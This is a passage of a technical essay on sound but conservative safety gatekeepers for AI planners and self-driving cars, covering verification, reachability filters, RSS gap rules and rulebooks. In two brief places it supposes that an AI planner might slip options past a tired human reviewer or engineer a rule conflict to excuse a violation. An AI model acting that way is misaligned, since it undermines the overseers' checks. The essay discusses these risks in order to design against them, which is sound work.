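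ARIA moved the money to the tools and widened the third part to include software-only projects. By May 2026, with less hope of a timely international agreement on gatekeepers, Dalrymple's successor, Ammann, had also turned the programme towards making society more resilient.

Ammann's second thesis starts from a different problem: AI agents write software much faster than anyone can check it. The programme aims to produce, by the end of 2027, an open-source toolkit that lets many AI agents build mathematical models and proofs together while a small team of people reviews the specifications and assumptions. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where Dalrymple's leading example was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. An earlier programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, produced verified software that withstood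 sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a helicopter.

Ammann's programme now invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will try to break each system.

### What remains untested

ARIA's change of course is no evidence against conservative predicates, because it did not happen in response to users finding a gatekeeper too restrictive or to its proofs failing. But the change also removed the experiment that might have produced evidence for them. Nobody has yet put a powerful AI planner behind a gatekeeper in a business, counted the good plans it rejected, and seen whether the business kept using the gatekeeper.

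The new projects will only partly answer that question. A firewall's designers can know almost exactly what its code does, so they lose little by over-approximating. In an electricity grid, much of the loss would come from the world model, which must allow for weather, equipment failures and customer behaviour. A firewall that survives every attack would be good evidence of soundness, but it would not show how many useful schedules a grid's gatekeeper would reject.

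Ammann still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later applications, and wants some of them to have certified performance as well as certified safety. A trial in one of these areas could measure the loss directly. For example, an operator could run the gatekeeper alongside the existing control room for a year and calculate how much more its approved schedules would have cost. The second thesis does not commit the programme to such a trial.

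### Could an open-ended AI system have the same advantages?

Rust and Auto GCAS are only two cases, and they are well known because they succeeded. Still, they differ from the factory guards in ways that might explain their success. Some of those differences would be hard to reproduce for an AI agent that can take on almost any task.

The people who put up with the check also benefit from it. The pilot who loses control to it for a few seconds is the one who survives, and Google's programmers have fewer faulty changes to withdraw. Someone who uses an AI agent would benefit in the same way from a gatekeeper that stopped the agent from deleting their files, but would notice much less benefit from one that prevented harm to strangers.

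Auto GCAS also has the advantage of waiting until the last moment, so almost every takeover is obviously justified and the Air Force can count the lives saved. A gatekeeper that enforces a conservative predicate acts early, and most of the plans it blocks are harmless, so the user can't tell when a refusal has prevented a disaster.

Rust's exception for unsafe code depends on claims that a reviewer can check. A reviewer can tell from a few lines of code whether two parts of an array overlap, but it is much harder to tell whether an unusual business plan will harm anyone. The number of exceptions could also overwhelm the reviewers. If an agent took 10,000 actions a day and 4 per cent needed an exception, reviewing them at five minutes each would take more than 33 hours a day. And a programmer who writes an unsafe block is normally trying to make it correct, whereas a planner that searches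 for high-scoring options may find ones that get past a tired reviewer.

A conservative check can become steadily more precise only if someone can recognise its false rejections. Memory safety has an exact definition, so Rust's developers could confirm that a rejected program was safe and then improve the rule. For an agent that negotiates contracts or advises patients, experts may disagree about whether a rejected action was safe. Relaxing the rule would then be a guess, and could just as easily make the rule unsound as make it more precise.

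An AI that writes software is in a much better position because it can use Rust's existing compiler. When the compiler rejects a safe program, the AI can rewrite it, which takes some computing time rather than an afternoon of the user's time. Dalrymple makes a similar argument for proofs. An AI can pass a set of tests with code that works only on those tests, but a proof checker accepts code only if it is correct in every case the specification covers.

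## How much conservatism can be removed without losing soundness?

Rust's developers changed their compiler to accept more safe programs without accepting unsafe ones. Designers of an AI gatekeeper can often do the same, but the method depends on what causes the false rejections. Measurement can correct a pessimistic world model, and better proof methods can strengthen a weak verifier, but neither allows behaviour that the specification forbids by design.

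### Measuring the brakes

In the two-car example, the designers assumed that the follower brakes at only 4 m/s². Suppose tests establish that it brakes at 6 m/s² or better. Its braking distance falls from 112.5 m to 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 m, and the required gap becomes

30 + 75 − 56.25 = 48.75 m

instead of 86.25 m. A lane can then carry about 2,000 cars an hour, up from 1,200. The rule remains sound as long as the new assumption holds.

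Tests can't prove such an assumption. If 3,000 emergency stops all reach a deceleration of 6 m/s², the designers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one stop in 1,000 would fall short, but only for roads, tyres and loads like those in the tests. Ruling out rarer failures takes more tests. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a car with two obstacle sensors, the designers could count joint failures instead of assuming that the sensors fail independently. But to be 95 per cent confident that both sensors miss fewer than one obstacle in 100,000, they would need to test about 300,000 obstacles without a joint miss.

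Brakes also wear and roads get wet, so a runtime monitor has to check that the assumption still holds. It might check for rain and wheel slip during ordinary braking. When it raises the alarm, the assumed braking drops back to 4 m/s², and a gap of 48.75 m is then too short at 30 m/s. Slowing to about 25 m/s makes that gap long enough. Until the car has slowed down, an emergency stop by the leader could cause a crash, so the monitor should raise the alarm while the brakes can still deliver more than 6 m/s².

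### Refining a proof where it fails

A verifier that discards detail to save work can restore some of it where a proof fails. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which *Detecting Spurious Counterexamples Efficiently in Abstract Model Checking* (2011) credits to Clarke and colleagues, automates this:

1. Sort the system's states into a few coarse groups. Assume that the system can move from one group to another if any state in the one leads to any state in the other.
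2. Look for a path through the groups from the start to an error. If there is none, accept the system.
3. If there is a path, check whether the real system can follow it. If it can, reject the system, because the danger is real.
4. If it can't, the path is spurious. Split the groups so that the path disappears, and go back to step 2.

The groups allow everything the real system can do, and each split removes only behaviour that the system could never produce, so the check stays sound however many times the verifier splits them.

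In the earlier example from Yang and colleagues, where y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₁ − x₂ and z = y₁ + y₂, interval analysis could not prove that z is at most 2.5, because it let x₂ be 1 in one sum and 0 in the other. A checker that refines its analysis can split the range of x₂ and examine each half:

| Range of x₂ | Upper bound for y₁ | Upper bound for y₂ | Upper bound for z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
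| 0.5 to 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

One split is enough to accept the program. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) describes a way to find useful splits automatically using interpolants. An interpolant is a fact that follows from one part of a spurious path and contradicts the rest, such as "x₂ is 1" here.

With k equal pieces, the upper bound for z is 2 + 1/k. Proving a limit of 2.1 therefore takes ten pieces, and the checker would split forever trying to prove a limit of exactly 2, even though the program stays within it. If the checker records the formula z = 2x₁, it can prove both limits without splitting, so the kind of detail it restores matters as much as the amount.

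*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Generalized Graph Transformation Systems (Full Version)* (2025) shows that an idealised version of the loop that always examines the shortest path first is a semi-decision procedure. It will eventually find any real danger, but it may never finish on a safe system. A gatekeeper has to stop the loop at some point and reject whatever is still unproved.

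### Stepping in at the last safe moment

Controllers lose safe behaviour when their designers know only part of the largest safe set, which contains every state from which the controller can stay out of danger. Reachability analysis finds the whole set by working backwards from failure:

1. Start with the unsafe states.
2. Add every state from which the surroundings can force the system into this collection at the next step, whatever the controller does.
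3. Repeat until there is nothing left to add. The remaining states form the largest safe set.

The earlier car could pull over onto a hard shoulder when an obstacle blocked its lane. If the designers declare only "Crash" unsafe, the analysis adds no other unsafe states, because a blocked car can still pull over. If they also declare "Shoulder" unsafe, the analysis adds "Blocked" and then "Driving", which leaves only "Parked" safe.

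A filter built on this set lets the main controller act freely inside the set and overrides it only at the edge. Engineers call this filter least restrictive because any filter that intervened later could not guarantee safety in the same model.

For continuous motion, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes how close the system will come to the unsafe set from each state, given the best possible control and the worst possible behavior of the surroundings. If this value is zero or less, the surroundings can force a failure. In the two-car example, with brakes of 4 m/s², the value is the gap minus 86.25 m. At a gap of 100 m, the value is 13.75 m, so the filter does not intervene. This filter is exact for its model, but it rejects many safe gaps if the real brakes are better than the modeled ones.

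The standard method computes the value at every point of a grid. With 81 points in each dimension, a three-dimensional problem has 531,441 points. A 13-dimensional model of a quadrotor drone would need about 6 × 10²⁴, too many for any computer. Researchers therefore train neural networks to estimate the values, but an estimate that is too high can make an unsafe state look safe.

### Teaching a network to err on the safe side

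DeepReach, an earlier learned method, penalises errors in both directions equally during training. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, instead train the network to underestimate:

- The system can't end up with a better worst moment than its present one, so a state's value never exceeds its present distance from the unsafe set. ConDR builds this ceiling into the network's formula.
- The true value satisfies an equation that relates its changes over time to its changes between neighbouring states. ConDR mainly penalises departures from the equation that could make the estimate too high, and aims for a point a small margin ε to the safe side.
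- A further penalty keeps the network from declaring every state unsafe.

Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution of this shifted problem never exceeds the true value and is at most ετ below it, where τ is the time horizon of the analysis. A trained network only approximates that solution, so the theorem does not guarantee that the network is sound.

They tested the method on a pursuit between two aircraft, described in three or six dimensions, for which they could calculate the true unsafe set. MADR, another earlier method, adds simulated flights to the training.

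| Method | Unsafe states missed (3D) | Safe states rejected (3D) | Unsafe states missed (6D) | Safe states rejected (6D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReach | 0.22% | 0.59% | 1.23% | 0.32% |
| MADR | 2.66% | 0.21% | 1.96% | 0.40% |
| ConDR | 0.09% | 0.71% | 0.06% | 0.65% |

ConDR missed the fewest unsafe states and rejected the most safe ones. To see whether it was merely more cautious, Givens and colleagues adjusted each method's threshold until it missed less than 1 per cent of the unsafe states. In three dimensions, ConDR then classified 8.82 per cent of all states as unsafe, compared with 8.86 for MADR, 9.00 for DeepReach and a true figure of 8.63. In six dimensions, ConDR's 7.63 per cent was no better than DeepReach's 7.60, although the abstract describes ConDR's unsafe sets as smaller, without qualification.

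ConDR's advantage was clearer when the methods served as filters. In the three-dimensional version, the researchers started the aircraft in states known to be safe and had the pursuer fly straight at its target. Without a filter, 17.8 per cent of the runs ended in a collision. DeepReach reduced this to 4.6 per cent and ConDR to zero, and each intervened in roughly 5.5 per cent of the steps. Raising the threshold of the earlier methods also eliminated the collisions, but they then intervened 60 to 80 per cent more than ConDR. Placing the boundary better therefore achieved the same safety with much less interference than adding a uniform margin to a poorly placed one.

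In the six-dimensional version, ConDR still collided in 7.8 per cent of the runs that started from safe states and faced an adversary trained to cause collisions. A guarantee would require a bound on the network's error over the whole range of states. Givens and colleagues estimated such a bound from 200,000 samples, but their estimate gives only statistical assurance, and only for 99 per cent of the range.

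They also left out the penalty against declaring everything unsafe. The resulting filter labelled every state unsafe, so it was a vacuous predicate. It always overrode the main controller and steered by values that meant little. The aircraft collided in 34.8 per cent of runs, about twice as often as with no filter.

### Proofs written by AI

Each method so far looks for a particular kind of proof. A gatekeeper can instead ask the AI to supply any kind of proof, and then only has to check it. A safe output is then rejected only if nobody can prove it safe in the time available. Because of undecidability, some safe outputs will always be rejected, but a better prover reduces their number without any change to the checker. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the AI writes nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the AI has to try again.

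Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the company's work with Theorem on 123 open-source libraries. The researchers started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes, but cover only the inputs they try. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic expressed the expected results as properties of the compiled programs, and Claude proved them for 239 entry points. The proofs show that each program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, on every input under 64 MB. The work took a few weeks, and the proof checker Rocq checked the proofs.

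OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a proof of about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes. A gatekeeper could use the same ability to repair a correctly rejected program so that it passes.

For comparison, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) note in *The proof is in the spec* that the proof of seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines of C, took years of expert work. But that proof showed that seL4 does exactly what its specification requires, which is more than showing that a program exits normally, since a program can do that and still return a wrong answer. Claude also went further in one case, proving that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression library conforms to the published standard.

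The proofs do not cover multithreaded programs, libraries that load while a program runs, or faulty hardware. They apply to RISC-V processors, while most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM. Claude also failed to prove some of its targets. A gatekeeper would have to reject every unproved target, including any that are safe but hard to prove.

Others have begun to extend the method to more common processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof that covers a complete run of an x86 program under Linux. This is harder than on RISC-V, partly because the standard x86 software is more intricate. Its routine for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, compared with 14 and 4 in the RISC-V version.

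### What the specification forbids on purpose

Better proofs don't help if the rule itself forbids a safe action. Suppose a gatekeeper requires both the road authority's flat 100 m and a proof that the cars cannot collide at 30 m/s. The car needs whichever gap is larger:

| Verifier | Assumed braking of the follower | Gap the verifier can prove safe | Gap the car needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the leader's braking distance | 4 m/s² | 142.5 m | 142.5 m |
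| Ignores the leader's braking distance | 6 m/s² | 105 m | 105 m |
| Includes it | 4 m/s² | 86.25 m | 100 m |
| Includes it | 6 m/s² | 48.75 m | 100 m |

Measuring the brakes saves 37.5 m with the weak verifier but nothing with the better one, because the flat rule is then the binding limit. Similarly, Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a conservative specification requires that an AI have no incentive to influence the outside world. An AI with an incentive to carry out an irrigation plan would violate this rule even if the plan were proved to harm nobody.

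The designers can recover some of this behaviour by making the rule depend on context. At 20 m/s, two cars with the original brakes need a gap of only 45 m. The authority could therefore require 50 m up to 20 m/s and 100 m above that, which is still easy to remember. But the gatekeeper must then recognise the context correctly. If both cars are travelling at 22 m/s and the speedometer reads 20, the rule allows a gap of 50 m when they need 52.25 m. The authority could apply the shorter gap only when the speedometer reads 18 m/s or less. This restores soundness but rejects a few more safe gaps.

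Other contexts are harder to verify. A DNA synthesis company might accept more sequences from licensed vaccine laboratories, but an attacker could then pose as one.

AI assistants can help designers find where a rule is wrong. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe, Hatfield-Dodds and colleagues, describes an agent that infers what should always be true of a piece of code and then searches for inputs that violate it. The agent found bugs in widely used packages such as NumPy and Pandas. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find violations of a program's implicit rules, and the simplest worked best.

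An assistant could search a safety predicate in the same way, for harmful behaviour that passes and harmless behaviour that fails. One confirmed harmful case shows that the predicate is unsound, but a confirmed harmless case shows only that this one behaviour is safe. To relax the rule to accept a whole set B of new behaviours, the designers must prove that everything in B is safe. For example, proving that 90 m is safe at 30 m/s doesn't prove that 80 m is safe, and 80 m is in fact unsafe with brakes of 4 m/s².

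Letting the AI write the new rule is riskier than letting it write the proof, because no checker can verify that a rule expresses what people want. Tolmach and Klaus describe a tool that translates mathematics into formal statements. Given the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45), it restricted x to whole numbers. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the translated claim applied to nothing and could be proved. They also cite a study in which specifications written by language models accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones, and AI judges missed a quarter of these failures. An assistant that wrote gatekeeper rules this badly would lose both soundness and useful behaviour.

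### What precision costs

Precise checks take more computation. If the refinement method has to split each of ten inputs into ten pieces, the checker has ten billion combinations to analyse. Designers can reduce the average time by running a crude check first and using a precise one only on the proposals it rejects. If the crude check takes a millisecond and accepts 90 per cent of proposals, and the precise one takes ten seconds, the average is about one second. But the precise check is still too slow for a car that needs a decision every tenth of a second, so the car has to rely on a backup controller when the crude check rejects a proposal.

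A more precise rule can also be harder for people to audit. A driver can check a flat 100 m against roadside posts, whereas the boundary that ConDR learns is spread over hundreds of thousands of numbers in a neural network. A machine can check a proof, but a person still has to read the statement it proves and the assumptions behind it. Leip's x86 proof assumes one specific processor, no outside interference with the program and a kernel that always grants certain memory requests. It also allows the program to crash during startup.

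Assumptions like these can fail without affecting the proof. AI agents built lean-zip, a file-compression program, and proved it correct in the language Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) reports that 105 million test runs found no memory errors in the program's own code, but did find two bugs that the proofs did not cover. One was in the runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs depend on.

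Designers can keep a margin for such surprises. Givens and colleagues made the pursuing aircraft faster and its target slower than the filter assumed. Collision rates stayed about the same until the change in speed roughly matched the margin ε, and then rose. A larger ε allowed for larger errors in the model but made the learned unsafe set fit the true one less closely.

The 86.25 m rule has a margin of this kind. If the follower's brakes weaken unnoticed from 6 to 4 m/s², a car that keeps 86.25 m still stops in time, but one that keeps the more precise 48.75 m hits the stationary leader at about 17 m/s.

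## What test should a conservative predicate have to pass?

The margin in a cautious rule makes a car harder to use in traffic. To decide how much margin to keep, designers need to know what the rule must allow as well as what it must forbid. Pérez-Acle turns this into a test for gatekeepers.

### The obligatory set

The obligatory set O contains the behaviours that a predicate must accept if the system is to be of use. The accepted set A passes the test if

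O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

The first inclusion rules out the vacuous predicate, unless O is empty. The second inclusion is soundness. The gatekeeper may accept or reject any safe behaviour outside O.

For programs, Pérez-Acle proves when this is possible:

- A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict exists exactly when some decidable set lies between O and P. A set is decidable if an algorithm can always determine whether a program belongs to it.
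- A gatekeeper that may keep searching forever instead of rejecting exists exactly when some confirmable set lies between O and P. A set is confirmable if an algorithm eventually accepts every member and never accepts anything else.

This holds because the programs that a working gatekeeper accepts form such a set, and the algorithm for any such set can serve as a gatekeeper.

Suppose O consists of all programs that load a number and return it. There are infinitely many of them, but all are harmless and a gatekeeper can recognise each one by its two instructions, so it can accept these and reject everything else. More useful templates would work the same way if someone proved that every program built from them was safe.

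If O contains every safe program, A has to equal P. No gatekeeper can then pass, because no algorithm can confirm every safe program without also accepting an unsafe one. Making some safe programs optional may not help. Suppose customers mark each request "mandatory" or "optional", and the gatekeeper must accept every safe program marked mandatory. Anyone could then confirm that a safe program is safe by marking it mandatory and submitting it, so this gatekeeper is impossible too. A company can therefore promise to run every program that fits a proven template, but not every safe program that a customer marks mandatory.

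The theorem guarantees that a suitable set exists, but not that anyone can find it. Any finite O of safe programs has such a set, since the gatekeeper could look programs up in a list, but somebody still has to establish that each listed program is safe.

Pérez-Acle counts the Linux verifier among the gatekeepers that accept such a set. Whether the verifier passes the test depends on what its users need. If O had included the two programs in BMC's original design, the verifier would have failed the test, because BMC's developers had to split them into seven programs.

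Many users need less than the theorem requires. A grid operator can do without most good schedules if the gatekeeper accepts one for each demand forecast. The designers could therefore list tasks instead of behaviours, and require A to contain at least one adequate way of doing each task. A predicate could pass this weaker test while rejecting most safe behaviour, as long as the AI can find the behaviour the predicate accepts.

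### A two-second gap

Suppose a car is useful on a motorway only if it can follow at a two-second gap, which is 60 m at 30 m/s. O then consists of all gaps of at least 60 m. The car actually needs about 38 m.

| Gap the rule requires | Sound? | Accepts 60 m? |
|---|---|---|
| 142.5 m | Yes | No |
| 86.25 m | Yes | No |
| 48.75 m | Yes | Yes |
| 30 m | No | Yes |

Only the 48.75 m rule passes the test. The designers obtained it by establishing that the brakes reach 6 m/s², and it still leaves more than 10 m to spare.

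The test also determines how much the designers must establish about the brakes. If the follower brakes at b, it needs a gap of 30 + 450/b − 56.25 m, which is no more than 60 m when b is at least 5.22 m/s². Designers who have established that the follower can brake at 6 m/s² could require the full 60 m instead of 48.75 m. The rule would still pass, and the follower would stop in time even if its brakes weakened to 5.22 m/s².

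Every behaviour in O has to be safe, so O must change with the conditions. On a wet road where the follower brakes at only 3 m/s², it needs a gap of 123.75 m at 30 m/s. A two-second gap at that speed is 60 m, which no sound rule can accept, so the designers have to give up either the speed or the two-second gap. At 9.6 m/s, a two-second gap is 19.2 m, which is just enough.

### How cautious is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety?

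The following-distance formula belongs to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Mobileye's set of rules for self-driving cars. The other rules cover cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and avoiding accidents that others might cause. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require the rules to be efficiently verifiable as well as sound and useful.

Verification is efficient because the car considers each neighbour separately. It calculates the highest acceleration that each one allows and obeys the lowest of these limits. This works because the rules never contradict each other. If a rule required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, it could conflict with the need to brake for the car in front.

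Requiring rules to be useful, meaning that they lead to agile driving, serves the same purpose as an obligatory set. But "agile" is too vague for a regulator to test, whereas a regulator can check whether the rules allow a car to follow another at 60 m.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof that the RSS rule for following another car is safe and optimal. If the rule is optimal, any excess caution probably comes from the numbers designers put into it. Studies of recorded traffic show how much those numbers matter.

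Althoff and Lösch, in *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, tested the fear that cars with provably safe gaps would keep so far back that others would constantly cut in. They used recordings of 6,101 vehicles on a US highway and 2,442 on a boulevard. They compared the recorded gaps with the smallest safe gap for a human who takes 2 s to brake fully and for a machine that takes 0.3 s:

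| Gaps that were too short | For a human | For a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Highway, normal following | 61.0% | 1.1% |
| Boulevard, normal following | 51.6% | 3.3% |
| Highway, just after a vehicle merged | 78.6% | 14.1% |
| Boulevard, just after a vehicle merged | 48.3% | 10.6% |

A machine could therefore drive almost exactly as people do and still keep a safe gap nearly all the time. But Althoff and Lösch assumed that both vehicles brake equally hard, at 8 m/s². When the speeds are also equal, the braking distances cancel and the follower needs only the distance it covers before braking, which is 9 m at 30 m/s. If the follower brakes at only 4 m/s², the same machine needs 65.25 m and fails the two-second test. The study shows that a safe gap can suit real traffic when brakes are well matched, but it doesn't show that every sound rule will.

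Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, judged RSS overly conservative. They tested it on 6,146 car-following episodes recorded in Shanghai, including 223 near-crashes. Their main change to the formula was to replace its worst-case acceleration before braking with the car's acceleration a moment earlier. Controllers with the modified rule drove faster and kept smaller gaps. RSS made at least 80 per cent of the near-crashes less severe.

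In the two-car example, dropping an assumed acceleration of 2 m/s² reduces the required gap from 102.75 to 86.25 m. This is sound only if the following car cannot speed up before it brakes. The manufacturer can ensure that because it controls the car's throttle, but it has no control over the lead car's brakes.

In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) argue that people are unlikely to want to use a car that keeps the same worst-case gap in every condition, from dry roads to icy hills. They propose dividing driving conditions into narrow categories, each with its own provable rule. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has recognised the right category.

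Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula can miss a crash when the follower has better brakes than the leader, because it compares only the cars' stopping points. In an example from Althoff and Lösch, the leader travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s², while the follower travels at 30 m/s and brakes at 10 m/s² after a one-second delay. Comparing the stopping points gives a required gap of about 8 m, but the cars need about 24 m to avoid colliding while they are still moving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' proof assumes that the follower has the weaker brakes, so designers who replace cautious figures with measured ones have to check that the proof still applies.

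How much a cautious rule burdens the driver also depends on how the car enforces it. Emergency braking systems act very late because a sudden stop for no reason is dangerous. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) points out that a system that brakes two seconds before impact would let a car at 10 m/s follow 3 cm behind one at 9.99 m/s, since the gap is closing so slowly. It proposes braking gently as soon as the gap becomes unsafe. A false alarm then slows the driver slightly instead of jolting them, so the system can use a stricter rule.

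The acceptable amount of caution also depends on the purpose. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous situations for testing self-driving software, describes the conservatism of RSS distances as desirable for guarantees on the road but counterproductive for its own search. It instead uses a shorter distance based on instant reactions and the hardest possible braking.

### Relaxing rules in a planned order

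RSS avoids contradictions by design, but other specifications may not. In the earlier example of a blocked lane, the designers declared both crashing and driving onto the hard shoulder unsafe, which left the car with no acceptable action. People under pressure might then switch off the whole check. The designers could instead decide in advance which rule to relax.

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, developed a method for this that the company nuTonomy used on its self-driving cars. In a rulebook, each rule measures how badly an outcome violates it, with zero meaning full compliance, and the rules are ranked by priority. According to *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026), outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule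 that x violates less.

Suppose avoiding a collision ranks above staying off the hard shoulder, and the blocked car has three options:

| Option | Speed of impact | Distance driven on the shoulder |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 20 m/s | 0 m |
| Pull over gradually | 0 m/s | 80 m |
| Pull over sharply | 0 m/s | 40 m |

Both ways of pulling over are better than carrying on, because the smaller impact justifies using the shoulder. Pulling over sharply is better than pulling over gradually, because nothing justifies the extra 40 m that the gradual option takes. The car therefore breaks the lower-priority rule by the smallest amount that avoids a collision.

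The example treats the shoulder as empty, although the designers banned it because someone might be standing there. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends the method to uncertain outcomes. Rulebooks can also leave two rules unranked, so they may not determine which option is better, and the designers then need another way to choose.

A simpler method is to multiply each violation by a weight and add the results, but this can let a lower rule outweigh a higher one. Suppose one option violates the top rule by 0.01 and another violates a lower rule by 5. If the top rule has a weight of 100 and the lower one a weight of 1, the first option scores 1 and the second 5, so the planner breaks the top rule. A weight above 500 would prevent this, but a violation of 0.001 would require a weight above 5,000. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) describes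 families of weights that give the ranked order for any two options once a parameter is large enough, but if violations can be arbitrarily small, no single setting works for every pair.

In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), a normal planner first looks for a path that satisfies every rule. If it finds none, a second planner minimises violations in order of rank. The first planner may fail because other drivers have broken the rules, the specification is too strict or an assumption is wrong. The paper recommends that a safety operator or an automated verifier approve any deliberate violation.

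The rulebook keeps part of the original guarantee. If avoiding collisions ranks above everything else and the car has an option that avoids them, it will choose such an option, provided that its model is right and its planner finds the best one. If every option leads to a collision, the rulebook guarantees only that the car will choose the least severe one by the rulebook's own measure. Lower rules are no longer guaranteed, because the car may break them whenever that reduces a higher-ranked violation. The designers therefore have to give top rank to every condition that must always hold, but the more conditions they rank there, the more likely those conditions are to conflict.

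Planned relaxation also ends when the conflict does, whereas factory workers who disabled a guard for one task usually left it disabled for others. But a planner that gains from breaking a lower-priority rule might create the conflict itself. For example, a delivery robot that saves time by crossing a flower bed could drive to a spot where every other route is blocked. To prevent this, the designers can require that the robot's own actions always leave it a way to follow every rule. Then only other people's behaviour or a false assumption could trigger a relaxation.

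### Who decides what must be allowed?

Developers gain from a large obligatory set because their product can do more, but people who never chose the product bear part of the risk. Dalrymple and colleagues write that the safety specification should encode society's criteria for risk, ideally determined by collective deliberation. For example, society could limit the annual frequency of harmful events of a given size, and developers of the riskiest systems would have to show they met that limit.

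That proposal mainly concerns what a system must not do, but the same process could settle what it must be able to do. Patients who need a gene therapy and people whom a released pathogen could infect both have a stake in what a DNA screener accepts. Users also know which tasks are essential, which is why the assessment of incentives to defeat machine guards examines each task.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the numbers in their formula. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* presents the model partly as a way to start a discussion among car makers, regulators and the public. Engineers need numbers to work with in the meantime, and Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for a software version of RSS, offers some. It calls them "only suggestions" and allows anyone to change them when necessary. If regulators do not act, defaults like these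 may become the standard.

Only some of these numbers are matters of fact. Engineers can measure how hard a car brakes, but they have no special authority to decide where assertive driving becomes aggressive. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as permitting assertive driving and forbidding aggressive driving, and argues that the line between the two depends on what a particular society accepts.

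A rulebook is one way to divide the work between a regulator and manufacturers. Censi and colleagues study which changes to a rulebook preserve its existing constraints. The regulator could fix the upper rules and let each manufacturer add its own at the bottom. A rule ranked below all the others can only break ties, so a manufacturer could not use it to override the regulator.

The strongest objection to an obligatory set is that any requirement to be useful brings commercial pressure into the specification. A developer that cannot prove a 60 m gap safe could fit better brakes or lower the car's speed, but it would be cheaper to just assume better brakes. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) shows how easily a desired gap can determine the assumption. It uses a braking figure of 6 m/s², chosen so that the RSS distance would roughly match a German rule of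 thumb of 50 m at 100 km/h. That is harmless for classifying recorded traffic, but a manufacturer that chose its figure this way would not know whether its cars could stop in time.

But the pressure exists anyway, and a written requirement at least lets outsiders inspect its effects. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues already give a partly commercial reason for wanting useful rules, since overly defensive driving would limit how many cars companies could deploy. If the requirement is explicit, a regulator can ask why the car needs a 60 m gap, demand proof that the gap is safe and test the brakes. If the designers remove anything they cannot prove safe from the obligatory set, the set cannot make the predicate unsound.

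This reply is convincing only if someone independent sets the safety assumptions before considering what the developer wants. Suppose an independent laboratory finds that the brakes can reliably decelerate the car at only 5 m/s². A two-second gap is then safe only up to about 26.7 m/s, so the developer has to reduce the car's top speed or improve its brakes.

Inspection is much harder where experts disagree about what is safe, such as in advising patients. The public could still object to particular items on a developer's list of what an AI agent must be allowed to do. But no inspector could check that the whole list lies within P, so a developer under commercial pressure could present a risky item as necessary.
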